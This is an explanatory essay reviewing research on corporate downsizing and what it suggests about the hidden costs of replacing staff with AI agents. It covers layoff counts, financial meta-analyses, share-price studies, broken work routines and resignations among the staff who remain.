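# What corporate downsizing research shows about the hidden costs of replacing staff with AI

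## Layoffs, routines and knowledge: the background

Downsizing is a planned cut in the number of people a firm employs, meant to improve the firm's performance. American managers have used it heavily since the 1980s, and researchers have studied for about as long whether it saves as much as managers expect and what else firms lose when staff leave. Since 2023 a growing number of employers have announced cuts and named artificial intelligence as a reason. Researchers did not design the older studies with AI in mind, and some of the findings apply to these firms much better than others.

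Using layoffs to improve a company's performance is a fairly new practice. According to Whetten and Cameron's mid-1990s chapter *Organizational-Level Productivity Initiatives*, American firms used to treat downsizing as a last resort in a slump and aimed it at hourly workers. Of the firms that cut blue-collar jobs in the first half of the 1980s, 90 percent cut no white-collar jobs. By 1990 downsizing had become a standard way to raise productivity, office staff had become its main target, and nearly all of the Fortune 1000 (the largest US companies by revenue) had downsized within five years.

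People also leave payrolls in other ways, and the differences affect what a firm loses. In voluntary turnover, the employee decides to leave. The firm normally keeps the job and hires a replacement, and departures come one at a time, so remaining colleagues can show the newcomer how things are done. Outsourcing moves the work to another company. Headcount falls, but people still do the work, sometimes the same people under a new employer. A plant closure ends both the jobs and the work at a site, so no remaining staff have to carry on with too few people. Older writing often counted closures as downsizing (Whetten and Cameron list them among its typical forms in the 1970s and 1980s), which is one reason studies that seem to cover the same thing can disagree.

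Early retirement offers fall between layoffs and voluntary departures, since the firm plans the cut but employees decide who goes. Whetten and Cameron cite an American Management Association survey of 1,005 companies in which more than 85 percent reported losing star performers this way. That percentage is imprecise because employers judged for themselves who was a star performer. Whetten and Cameron also say that firms often tried to hire the same people back as consultants after paying them to leave, which is stronger evidence that those people knew something the firms needed.

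### What an invoice clerk knows

A clerk at a mid-sized manufacturer might handle suppliers' bills under a half-page written procedure, which is to match each invoice to the purchase order and delivery note, then pay within thirty days. The clerk might also know that one packaging supplier always bills for full pallets, though its driver often drops off part-loads and the warehouse signs the delivery note without counting. So whenever that supplier's bill comes in, the clerk rings the warehouse supervisor, who counts what arrived. The clerk pays for that amount, and the buyer raises the difference on a monthly call with the supplier.

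The phone call, the count, the corrected payment and the word with the supplier form a routine, a repeated pattern of action that several people carry out together and that is only partly written down. (Economists also use "routine" in a different sense, as an adjective for repetitive work.) Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. Some of what the clerk knows would be easy to write down, such as the fact that this supplier overbills. But after eight years in the job, the clerk can also glance at a bill from an unfamiliar company and sense that something is off. If a colleague asked why, the clerk's answer would probably cover about half the cases.

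A firm that dismisses the clerk immediately loses the clerk's ability to spot incorrect bills. It can also lose the routine for dealing with them, even though the supervisor and the buyer still work there, because neither knew what prompted the clerk to call. The loss is hard to notice because the firm still pays its bills on time and the supplier has no reason to complain. The overpayments show up, if at all, in next year's packaging costs.

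In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance executives around the end of 2025 about which roles AI would replace and which it would enhance. The executives saw office and administrative support, such as data entry, as the most exposed to replacement. They expected the share of their employees who do routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028.

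### Drop the work, spread it, or give it to a machine

When a firm lays off the clerk who handles its bills, the bills still arrive. The firm can drop the work, for example by paying every bill under $500 unchecked. It can spread the work over the survivors, the employees who remain after a layoff, so that the buyer now approves invoices between other tasks. Or it can give the work to a machine. Today that may be an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Here it would read the bill, look up the order and release the payment. Firms often combine these options. The agent might pay the bills that match their orders and send the others to the buyer.

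Most downsizing research studies what happens when the remaining employees take on the work of those who left, because that is how most firms downsized. Whetten and Cameron observed that "entire functions are seldom removed", so the people who stay must do more with less unless the firm automates or redesigns the work. Many firms did neither. Whetten and Cameron's chapter draws on a 1990 survey of 909 downsized US firms by Right Associates, a company that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. More than 80 percent of the remaining employees received no training in new ways of working, and fewer than half of the firms revised their administrative, reporting or production systems when they cut staff.

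The effects of job cuts seem to depend a good deal on when and how a firm reorganizes the work. Whetten and Cameron summarize a 1992 dissertation by Sarah Freeman, who compared 30 manufacturers. Firms that redesigned the work first, and used the redesign to decide which jobs to cut, did better on productivity, quality and competitive position than firms that cut first and redesigned afterwards. The comparison relies on perceptions of how each firm stood against its competitors, not on direct measures of output, and firms that plan ahead are probably better run in other respects too. Still, it is a reason not to treat all headcount cuts alike.

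AI substitution means giving an AI system work that employees did, and cutting or not refilling their jobs. It shrinks the payroll as downsizing does, but in terms of lost knowledge it looks more like replacing a worker. When a firm cuts staff and spreads their work among the remaining employees, each has more to do but already knows the firm. A buyer who takes over the invoices, for example, has at least heard of the packaging supplier. When a firm replaces its invoice clerk with a new hire or an AI agent, a newcomer handles the same volume of bills. The most relevant evidence is therefore about turnover, and how cost, quality and accidents change when inexperienced people take over a job from experienced ones.

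An AI agent is only partly comparable to a new employee. It may know accounting rules better than the clerk it replaces, and it can search all the firm's written records in minutes, but it has no access to what was never written down. It doesn't spend two weeks learning from the outgoing clerk unless someone arranges an equivalent, and it may not carry what it learns from one invoice to the next unless its builders provided for that. Where it passes difficult cases to the remaining staff, the older findings about overloaded layoff survivors also apply.

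### How many jobs

An AI-attributed layoff is one for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI does the work. The definition is based on employers' announcements because the available counts are too.

Figures for AI-related layoffs usually come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tallies announced US job cuts each month, along with the reasons employers give. It attributed about 55,000 cuts to AI in 2025, a figure that Fortune (2026) and many others have repeated. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that Challenger's count for January to November 2026 was 142,393, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

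Over the same months, total announced cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), so AI's share rose from just under 5 percent to 21 percent. That rise somewhat overstates the trend. More than half of the fall in the total came from government employers, who had cut very heavily in 2025, and this would have raised AI's share even if no company had changed its behaviour. The number of cuts attributed to AI, which grew to 2.6 times its earlier level, is a better guide.

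Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Challenger's total since May 2023 had passed 180,000 by August 2026, as reported in The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026). Both tallies draw on public announcements and largely overlap, so adding them would count many of the same jobs twice. Either total is small relative to the US workforce. The 208,000 layoffs, spread over three and a half years, equal about one in 600 of the roughly 125 million jobs that Fortune uses as its base.

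The number of announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Lichtenberg reports 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, and 1,265 in October. A few large companies can greatly change a month's total, which explains some of the variation. The series tracks what companies choose to announce and when, so the drop does not mean that AI became that much less useful to employers. Companies also announce cuts before making them. Blumenfeld notes that Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

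### Why the label misleads in both directions

Some firms credit AI for cuts that they would have made anyway, or made for another purpose. "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear," the expert Cappelli said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. Another expert, Zhao, argued there that many of the layoffs move money around rather than directly replace anyone. A company might cut staff in one product area to pay for another where it plans to use AI more heavily. In that case, although the press release mentions AI, AI isn't doing the dismissed employees' work, because the firm has dropped that work or spread it among other staff.

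*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues found that AI investments and AI-related job cuts rise together. Ma interprets this as a sign that managers treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. The correlation alone doesn't show whether firms cut jobs because AI had taken over the work or because they needed the cash. But some companies began layoffs before investing in AI, so they had to handle the work some other way in the meantime.

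Even in customer service, where chatbots arrived early, only 20 percent of the 321 leaders surveyed in October 2025 by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, had reduced staff because of AI. Gartner's analysts attributed most of the recent cuts more to broader economic conditions than to automation alone. The survey predates the jump in AI-attributed layoffs during 2026, so the share may well be higher now.

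A weak economy and automation can also both cause the same layoff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for downturns to make their automation layoffs. In such a case, the recession explains why a clerk is laid off this year, and the software explains why the job never comes back. An employer that cites "economic conditions" is telling the truth, but the job is then left out of the count of layoffs attributed to AI.

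Goldman's count misses far more when no layoff happens, because it leaves out hiring freezes, unposted vacancies and teams that shrink as people retire. Firms may replace staff in these ways more often than through layoffs. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* describes a New York Fed survey from August 2025 in which 1 percent of the service firms that used AI had laid people off because of it in the previous six months, while 12 percent had hired fewer people. Another 11 percent had hired more, so the net effect on jobs was unclear. In a St. Louis Fed survey in May 2026, an accounting firm said that extra capacity from AI had reduced its need for a planned expansion, and a restaurant operator said that automated order-taking had eliminated a drive-thru position. Neither change would necessarily appear in a count of layoffs. But when a clerk retires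 and an AI agent takes over the invoices, the firm loses the same knowledge as if it had dismissed the clerk.

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the uncounted part might be. Scaled up to the whole economy, the executives' answers implied about 502,000 fewer US jobs in 2026 because of AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 262,000 to 741,000. That is under 0.4 percent of the workforce. Large firms expected to shrink and small firms to grow slightly, and half of the respondents said that AI would replace no roles. The 502,000 is a forecast of the net change in headcount, by whatever route, so it can't be compared directly with the 55,000 announced layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, as Fortune did when it reported a ninefold increase. A fairer comparison is with the 142,393 cuts that employers had attributed to AI by the end of November 2026. If the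 executives' forecast was accurate, which it may not have been, announcements captured less than a third of the change.

Lawmakers have tried to get better numbers by asking employers directly. Since 2025, New York's form for advance notice of mass layoffs has asked whether AI played a part, and Giella reports that no employer said yes in the first year. Perhaps AI caused none of those layoffs. It is also possible that employers didn't mention AI because doing so, though it pleases shareholders, would only bring questions from a state labour department. An employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed blamed the lack of yes answers on vague guidance about what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

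California has gone further by requiring employers, from July 2027, to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state will publish a quarterly summary. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law's size thresholds for employers and layoffs are unchanged. The summary will therefore also leave out a single clerk's job that nobody refills.

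## Company finances after layoffs

A firm that dismisses its invoice clerk saves a salary immediately, and the saving is easy to find in the accounts. Overpayments to a packaging supplier that the clerk would have caught are harder to find. Researchers studying whether layoffs benefit firms financially therefore tend to look at overall measures such as share prices, profits and sales instead of individual costs. These measures should suffer if the hidden costs outweigh the saved wages, but they also depend on many other things, including whatever led the firm to cut staff.

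### Adding up 905 correlations

*Short-term pain for long-term gain* (Steel and House, 2024) is the most comprehensive attempt to pool this research. It is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. Steel and House found about 8,000 publications in their searches and kept 114. Each had to separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals for misconduct, cover more than ten firms, and use real financial figures instead of managers' impressions of performance. From these studies they took 905 correlations between downsizing and financial performance, measured at various times before, during and after the cuts.

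A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to +1. Here a negative number means that downsizing goes together with worse results. Steel and House separated within-firm studies, which track only firms that downsized over time, from between-firm studies, which compare firms that downsized with firms that did not. They also separated share prices, which reflect what investors expect, from accounting measures such as return on assets, which record past results.

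| Measure | When | r | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price, all layoffs | Day of the announcement | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| Mostly share price, defensive cuts (firm already in decline) | Around the announcement | −0.23 | −0.29 to −0.15 |
| Mostly share price, offensive cuts (no decline) | Around the announcement | +0.10 | 0.01 to 0.18 |
| Profitability against firms that did not cut | Second year after | −0.10 | −0.18 to −0.03 |
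| Profitability against firms that did not cut | Later | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.01 |
| Profitability against the firm's own past | Second year after | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
| Profitability against the firm's own past | Later | −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.04 |

These are small effects. A correlation of −0.10 means that downsizing is associated with 1 percent of the variation in profitability, since that share is the square of the correlation. If 100 firms that cut staff and 100 that did not were ranked together by profitability, about 46 of the firms that cut would land in the top half, compared with about 54 of the others. Knowing only that a company had laid people off would therefore barely help in guessing whether its profits were above average. Even the −0.23 correlation for firms already in decline corresponds to only about 5 percent of the variation.

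A weak correlation can still go with a substantial difference in profit. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of −0.10 means their averages differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If profit margins in an industry have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference is about two points, which is a lot for a firm with a margin of eight percent.

A firm that spends 30 percent of its revenue on wages and cuts a tenth of its payroll would add three percentage points to its margin if nothing else changed. Yet the only significant positive result in the meta-analysis is a small rise in share price for offensive cuts. Either something offsets the savings or the firms that cut were already declining, and the averages don't show which.

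### What a share price can pick up

Researchers use event studies to measure how layoff announcements affect share prices. An event study estimates what a share would have returned without the news and subtracts that from its actual return over a few days around the announcement, which gives the abnormal return. If the market rises 1 percent on the day and a share that normally moves with it falls 0.5 percent, the abnormal return is −1.5 percent. *How Do Shareholders Respond to Downsizing* (Capelle-Blancard and Couderc, 2007) reviewed 41 event studies covering about 15,000 announcements from 1970 to 2001.

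The method assumes that investors work all public information into the share price at once, so it measures what they expected when they heard the news. It can't measure a cost that nobody foresaw, such as a supplier overbilling for years.

*Stock investors' reaction to layoff announcements* (Eshghi and Astvansh, 2023) pooled 34,594 announcements from 78 studies and found an average abnormal return of −0.549 percent, a loss of about $55 million for a company worth $10 billion. Individual studies ranged from about −5 percent to +2 percent. Investors reacted negatively when the layoff was a response to trouble such as falling demand, but did not react, on average, when firms presented it as proactive cost control. They reacted more negatively to larger cuts.

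Steel and House's split between defensive and offensive cuts also suggests that much of the fall in share price comes from what a layoff reveals about the company. When a carmaker drops a shift because orders have dried up, investors learn that orders are weak. The share price would probably have fallen even if the company had announced the weak orders and kept the workers.

Eshghi and Astvansh point out that a firm may avoid the penalty by framing a layoff as proactive. This gives managers a reason to describe layoffs as "restructuring around AI", which is a strongly proactive framing.

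The pooled studies disagree on how investors' reactions have changed over time and how strong they are. Eshghi and Astvansh found that investors have become less punitive over the years. Steel and House found negative reactions in the 1980s, no significant reaction in the 1990s and negative reactions again in the 2000s. Their figure for the day after an announcement, −0.09, is much weaker than the −0.23 they attribute to Capelle-Blancard and Couderc, who appear to have counted several results from the same study as if each were independent. None of the pooled studies found an average reaction close to the one a bad earnings report can cause.

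Steel and House found no significant relationship between downsizing and share prices from the second day after the announcement onward, including beyond two years. The evidence is good for the first days but weak for the longer run, because very few of the studies followed share prices for more than a month.

### Failing firms cut more

The largest correlation in the meta-analysis (−0.32) is between downsizing and firms' earlier performance. In the 1980s, firms that downsized were already performing much worse than firms that did not. Steel and House found no such link in the 1990s, when healthy companies took up downsizing as ordinary management practice. In the 2000s, downsizing was again linked to earlier performance, but this time to a fall in the firm's own results (−0.16).

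Firms in trouble lay off staff more often than other firms do, so their profits may be low before the layoff as well as after it. Because of this selection problem, finding that downsizing companies earn less doesn't necessarily show that downsizing reduced their earnings.

An invented example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose the normal profit margin in an industry is 8 percent. In one bad year, 20 firms drop to 2 percent. Some have a lasting problem, and others had a run of bad luck, such as a lost lawsuit or a late product. Ten of the 20 lay off staff and ten do not. Two years later the margins look like this:

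| Group | Margin in the bad year | Margin two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling firms that cut staff | 2% | 5% | +3 points |
| Struggling firms that kept their staff | 2% | 6% | +4 points |
| Rest of the industry | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The best estimate is that layoffs reduced firms' recovery by one point, since firms that cut staff gained three points and struggling firms that kept their staff gained four. Comparing the firms that cut only with their own past would wrongly credit layoffs with the whole three-point gain. Comparing them with the rest of the industry, which they still trailed by three points, would overstate the harm.

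Most of the recovery in both struggling groups is regression to the mean. An unusually bad result is usually followed by a more ordinary one, because it was partly due to luck that doesn't repeat. Similarly, a firm that cuts staff in its best year ever will probably see its margin slip afterwards whatever it does, which will make the layoff look worse than it was.

The comparison with similar firms can also favor layoffs. If the struggling firms that kept their staff had recovered to only 4 percent, the same calculation would show a one-point gain from the layoffs.

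In the meta-analysis, firms that cut staff were less profitable than other firms in the second year after the layoffs (−0.10), but they had already been less profitable two or more years before (−0.16). The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of change, though there is no sign that the gap widened after the layoffs. This looks a lot like selection, meaning that less profitable firms were more likely to cut staff in the first place.

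The within-firm result is harder to dismiss. Two or more years after cutting staff, firms were less profitable than they had been in the past (−0.12). If most had cut during a temporary slump, regression to the mean would have pushed this number up. Some firms may have been in lasting decline, like a newspaper that loses readers every year, and some may have cut at a peak. The layoffs may also have done damage that took a while to show up in the accounts, as one would expect if firms lose knowledge that they need only now and then.

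Steel and House acknowledge that their data can't settle how downsizing affects a firm's finances, since no one can observe how the firm would have done had it kept its staff. They also warn that bankrupt firms drop out of the data. A few studies have found that bankruptcy is more likely after downsizing, so the true effects could be worse than the averages.

### Where the damage seems larger

Researchers can partly account for existing differences between firms that downsize and firms that don't by comparing firms that had similar results before the cut. Guthrie and Datta (2008), in *Dumb and Dumber*, studied US manufacturers this way. After controlling for earlier performance and other features of the firms and their industries, they still found that downsizing was associated with lower profitability afterwards. The drop was larger in industries that were growing, spent heavily on research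 and development, or used relatively little capital.

That pattern fits the idea that lost knowledge is part of the cost. In research-heavy work with little machinery, much of a firm's value lies in what its employees know, and in a growing market it soon needs those employees again. Guthrie and Datta measured industry conditions, not knowledge, so this is an interpretation. Their statistical controls can account for last year's poor profits, but not for trouble that only managers know about, such as a big customer privately telling them it is leaving. If managers cut staff because they see trouble coming, profits will fall after the layoff for reasons that don't appear in earlier accounts.

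Many of the companies now announcing AI-related cuts are in software and business services, which are closer to the industries where Guthrie and Datta found the worst results after downsizing than to steelmaking. But their study sampled manufacturers from before 2008, so it is a weak basis for predictions about these companies.

Not every study finds harm. A review of 55 studies of downsizing and company performance called the findings equivocal, with very little agreement about whether layoffs create value. Some of that disagreement must come from the comparisons the studies make. Following firms out of a slump and ranking them against healthy competitors will give opposite answers about the same events, as in the invented example.

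Some of the variation in results probably reflects real differences between layoffs. Steel and House looked for what separates good outcomes from bad ones and found almost nothing. Firm size, country and ownership made no substantive difference, nor did it matter whether a study used announced or actual cuts. They suggest that researchers look inside the firm at who leaves, what work remains and how the organization changes. Large databases of public companies rarely contain this information. The case for hidden costs also depends on it, because a ten percent staff cut can remove a tenth of every team or one whole product line, and the accounts show the same number of departures either way.

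### Car buyers

Lost sales are a hidden cost of layoffs that can arise even when a company loses no knowledge. In *The Commercial Consequences of Collective Layoffs*, Landsman and Stremersch studied 205 layoff announcements by 20 major car brands in nine countries between 2000 and 2015. More than 300,000 employees lost their jobs. After two-thirds of the announcements, the brand sold fewer cars in the country of the layoff over the next year than it had the year before. The average drop was 6.6 percent.

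Landsman and Stremersch then estimated what each brand would have sold without the announcement. Actual sales were 8.7 percent lower. This gap is larger than the raw drop in sales because, by their estimate, sales would otherwise have grown slightly.

Customers also responded less to the brands' advertising and became more sensitive to price. The companies typically spent 16 percent less on advertising in the country than the model predicted, which may explain part of the lost revenue.

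This is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the 8.7 percent figure depends on an accurate prediction of sales without the layoff. Car companies plan years ahead, and one may close a plant because it knows that its next car will sell poorly. If the prediction doesn't account for this, those lost sales will be wrongly counted as an effect of the layoff. Layoffs may also worry car buyers more than shampoo buyers, because people buy a car only every few years and want the maker to be around to honour the warranty. Landsman and Stremersch measured demand, so their study doesn't show whether the cars themselves got worse.

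### First returns from AI-linked cuts

The studies in Steel and House's collection were published, on average, about ten years after the midpoint of the period they covered, so none of this research covers companies that replaced staff with today's AI. The newer evidence is more relevant but much weaker.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies all had at least $1 billion in annual revenue and were testing or using AI agents, "intelligent automation" or other autonomous technology. About 80 percent reported workforce reductions. Nearly the same share reported reductions among companies with a high return on these technologies as among those with modest gains or losses. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concluded that reductions may free up money in the budget but do not produce a return.

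The survey supports only the narrower claim that whether a company cut staff is a poor guide to whether its executives are happy with their return. That could be true even if layoffs are useful. Poitevin told Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts." Small cuts could hardly change a billion-dollar company's returns in either direction. A yes-or-no question about reductions also groups a firm that dropped 20 people with one that dropped 2,000.

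Selection is a problem here too. A company may cut staff because its AI project is going well and it needs fewer people, or because the project is losing money and it has to pay for it. Angelo notes that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. If both kinds of company cut staff, their layoff rates could match even if some of the layoffs paid off well.

Gartner's survey covered 350 companies, about 70 of which made no cuts, so chance alone could create or hide a difference of about eight percentage points between two equal groups. Executives judged their own companies' returns, and the survey predates most of the AI-attributed layoffs of 2026. Gartner found that the companies with the best returns invested in skills and new roles. This may well be right, but Gartner also sells advice on making such investments.

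Ma and colleagues found that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs has so far been close to zero, although some companies' shares jumped, including those of the payments firm Block. Eshghi and Astvansh found a similar average for proactive layoffs in general, so investors appear to treat AI-related cuts like any other cost-cutting, at least in the first days.

TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a count by the broadcaster CNBC, gives a much gloomier figure. It says that 13 of 23 large US companies (56 percent) saw their shares fall after announcing AI layoffs, by 25 percent on average. That proportion is about what chance would produce. The average fall is also some 45 times the average reaction in Eshghi and Astvansh's data. Falls that large almost certainly reflect other bad news too, so they are weak evidence of how investors reacted to the layoffs.

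Ma's group also studied employees' views of AI, using comments about it from millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. These comments were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, especially about job security. After a company announced AI-related layoffs, its employees' comments about AI became much more negative. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were also more productive. How optimistic managers sounded about AI, in about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors, had no significant relationship with productivity.

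Ma suggests that layoffs frighten the remaining staff, who then resist the tools that should have made them more efficient. If so, replacing staff with AI has a hidden cost that ordinary downsizing lacks, because the firm needs the remaining staff's help to make the replacement work. An employee who expects to be laid off next has little reason to explain to the AI team how invoices are checked in practice.

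The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. A company in trouble may have lower productivity and gloomier staff for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Dismissed employees can also post on Glassdoor, so some of the sharp fall may come from people who have left and have no effect on how the remaining staff use AI. Ma's article reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with the savings on wages. The group's AI Sentiment Tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, but the layoff findings rest on hundreds of announcements.

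Employees dislike AI for reasons other than layoffs. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), only a quarter of the Glassdoor reviews that list AI as a drawback also mention layoffs. Axios reports that 27.5 percent of AI-related reviews were negative at companies whose leaders promoted AI faster than they put it to use, compared with 7.2 percent at companies that went ahead and used it. People choose whether to post reviews, and angry employees may be more likely to do so, but that applies to both groups of companies.

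Returns that look poor in 2026 could improve. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, finance executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured, probably because revenue takes a while to follow. Costs can also appear late. In Steel and House's data, the fall in firms' own profitability was significant only after two years or more. As of early December 2026, no company that has announced AI-attributed cuts since the start of 2025 has two full years of results since those cuts.

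## How routines break when people leave

Company accounts can't show which employees their colleagues relied on, so a smaller body of research studies the work inside firms. These studies treat the work as a set of routines and examine what happens to those routines when some employees leave.

The manufacturer's routine for catching its packaging supplier's overbilling works partly because each person knows a part of it. The clerk knows which bills to doubt, the supervisor can count a part-load quickly, and the buyer can raise the difference without souring the relationship. They also know who knows what. The clerk calls that supervisor because the one on the night shift just repeats what the driver wrote. When an unusual case comes up, such as one order arriving on two trucks a week apart, somebody has usually seen something like it before.

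When the clerk leaves and the buyer takes over approving the bills, the checking will most likely stop without anyone deciding to stop it. The clerk used to send the buyer a list of short deliveries, and the buyer may take the lack of a list as a sign that the deliveries are fine. The buyer might instead patch the routine by asking the warehouse for a count whenever there is time, which would catch some of the short deliveries, or work around the gap by negotiating a flat discount to cover them.

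People also skip steps they know well because they run out of time. strategy+business summarizes a 2008 working paper by Zeynep Ton, who spent four years studying a retail chain with more than 260 stores. Stores with too few, overworked employees were worse at following set processes, such as restocking shelves or returning unsold products to the manufacturer, and their profits suffered. Skipping a return costs nothing that day, but the store is left with goods it could have sent back. Ton compared staffing levels, not layoffs, but a layoff that spreads the same work over fewer people creates the same shortage of time.

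### Losing friends and losing duplicates

In *Network destruction*, Shah (2000) studied how survivors of a layoff at a consumer electronics firm reacted to losing friends and to losing "structural equivalents". Structural equivalents are people with similar positions in the firm's web of contacts, such as two clerks who deal with the same buyers and the same warehouse.

Survivors who lost friends became less well connected to the rest of the firm, while those who lost structural equivalents (coworkers with similar ties to others) became better placed in the firm's network and were more satisfied with their chances of promotion.

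That second result is good for the survivor but not necessarily for the firm. If one of two clerks leaves, the other becomes more important because everyone with a question about invoices now has only one person to ask. The firm loses that knowledge if the remaining clerk resigns or is also replaced. Shah's evidence comes from a single company and concerns survivors' positions and attitudes, not how well they did their work. Still, it suggests that a firm replacing staff with an AI agent should count how many people share each piece of know-how, as well as how many people it employs.

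### Small, medium and large cuts

If small cuts remove only slack and larger ones break routines, the size of a cut should matter, though its effect may not be linear. *Workforce Downsizing and Firm Performance* (Brauer and Laamanen, 2014) argues that a small cut makes a firm more efficient and leaves its routines intact, while medium and large cuts both disrupt them. After a medium cut, enough of the old routine is left that employees try to salvage it, and they end up with one that only half works. After a large cut, too little is left to repair, so the firm has to rethink the work and build new routines.

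This predicts that medium-sized cuts have the worst results. Brauer and Laamanen did find that large cuts tended to be more beneficial than medium ones. They suggest that firms patch their routines after medium cuts and rethink them after large ones. That is a plausible interpretation of the financial results, but other things could produce the same pattern.

Other results seem to contradict theirs. *Theoretical Perspectives on Downsizing*, by Arzuaga and Gandolfi, reviews a 12-year study by De Meuse and colleagues (2004), in which companies that cut more than 10 percent of their workforce did worse financially than companies that cut less. In Eshghi and Astvansh's data, investors also reacted more negatively to larger cuts.

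Both findings can be true, because a single dividing line at 10 percent puts medium and large cuts in the same group. In an invented example, small cuts raise the profit margin by half a point, medium cuts lower it by three points, and large cuts lower it by one point. If 30 firms make medium cuts and 10 make large ones, their margins fall by an average of two and a half points. Firms that cut less than 10 percent then look much better than firms that cut more, even though large cuts do less harm than medium ones. The example shows only that De Meuse's comparison can't rule out Brauer and Laamanen's curve.

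Selection could bias either comparison. Large cuts will look more harmful than they are if the most troubled firms make them, and less harmful than they are if firms that later go bankrupt drop out of the data. Arzuaga and Gandolfi cite a 2007 study that linked massive layoffs and frequent restructuring to a high risk of failure. If that is right, the firms that made large cuts and are still around to be compared later are disproportionately those whose redesign worked.

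In De Meuse's study, firms that had downsized trailed other firms on profit margin, return on assets and several other measures for five years, and then the difference disappeared. Firms that downsized three or more times in eight years did comparatively worse. Gilson and colleagues (2004), also in Arzuaga and Gandolfi's review, studied 67 organizations that had cut staff in two waves and found no sign that they got better at layoffs with practice. The organizations repeated their earlier approach.

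AI could plausibly replace staff through repeated cuts, since a system may take over one task in the spring and another in the autumn. A firm that removes 4 percent of its jobs each time might think of each cut as small. After four rounds, it has made a medium or large cut without the work ever breaking badly enough to force anyone to rethink how it is done.

### Half a team and an agent

If Brauer and Laamanen's argument also holds when AI replaces staff, a half-replaced team may do worse than either the old team or a fully redesigned process.

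Suppose six clerks each look after their own suppliers. The firm brings in an AI agent to pay every bill that matches its order, and dismisses three of the clerks. The other three now handle the exceptions for all the suppliers, half of whom they have never dealt with. They also stop seeing ordinary bills, which is how they used to learn what an odd one looked like. When a bill puzzles them, the colleague who could have explained it is gone. The firm still pays three salaries, plus the cost of the agent, and the old routine is damaged.

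A full redesign would start from the problem the routine solved. The warehouse could scan every pallet on arrival, and the firm could pay only for what it had scanned. Then nobody would need to know about the packaging supplier, and an agent could safely pay the bills because the count would already be in the records.

The evidence for this prediction is thin. It rests mainly on one study of company-wide cuts, in which no AI system took over the work. Sarah Freeman's comparison of 30 manufacturers supports part of it, since the firms that redesigned the work before choosing which jobs to cut did better. The prediction also doesn't imply that a firm should cut more deeply to escape the middle of the curve. Brauer and Laamanen attribute the benefit to rethinking the work, which a large cut merely forces people to do. It seems much better for a firm to redesign its invoice process while all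 six clerks are still there to explain what goes wrong with invoices.

### The resignations that follow

Managers can choose whom to lay off but not who resigns afterwards. *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs* (Trevor and Nyberg, 2008) used company-level data from several industries and found that downsizing predicts how many of the remaining employees quit, with a surprisingly large effect. According to the press release quoted in the blog post *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008), the study covered about 200 companies, and those that laid off just 0.5 percent of their workforce had an average turnover rate of 13 percent, 2.6 percentage points higher than companies that had not downsized.

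At a company of 1,000 people, that would mean laying off five and then losing 130 to resignation, compared with 104 at a similar company without layoffs. The 26 extra resignations are more than five times the number of layoffs.

Some later accounts make these figures confusing. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After Layoffs, There's Survivor's Guilt* gives 13 percent as the voluntary turnover rate at companies with "big staff cuts", but in the press release it is the rate at companies that laid off one employee in 200. The university's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* reports that a 1 percent cut leads to a 31 percent increase in voluntary turnover. That means a rise from the 10.4 percent rate at companies without layoffs to about 13.6 percent, though it is easy to misread as 31 percent of the staff leaving.

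If both figures come from the same model, the increase in resignations grows only from 2.6 to 3.2 points when the cut doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent of staff. Most of the extra resignations would then come from having a layoff at all, so the ratio of five resignations per layoff can't hold for a bigger cut. If it did, a company that dismissed a tenth of its staff would then see half of its workforce resign.

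Newer data support the idea that the effect tapers off. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing subsequent turnover after downsizing*, analysed 634 yearly observations from 317 firms. Voluntary turnover rose with the size of the cut, but at a declining rate. The increase was smaller at firms that made more use of collective performance pay, which ties part of people's earnings to group results.

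Layoffs may not cause all of these resignations. Some employees who see that their company is struggling would leave even if it dismissed no one. To support a causal reading, Trevor and Nyberg measured how committed employees felt to their organization, and found that lower commitment helped explain the link between downsizing and resignations. Bad news about the business could also lower commitment, so this finding strengthens their case but doesn't prove it.

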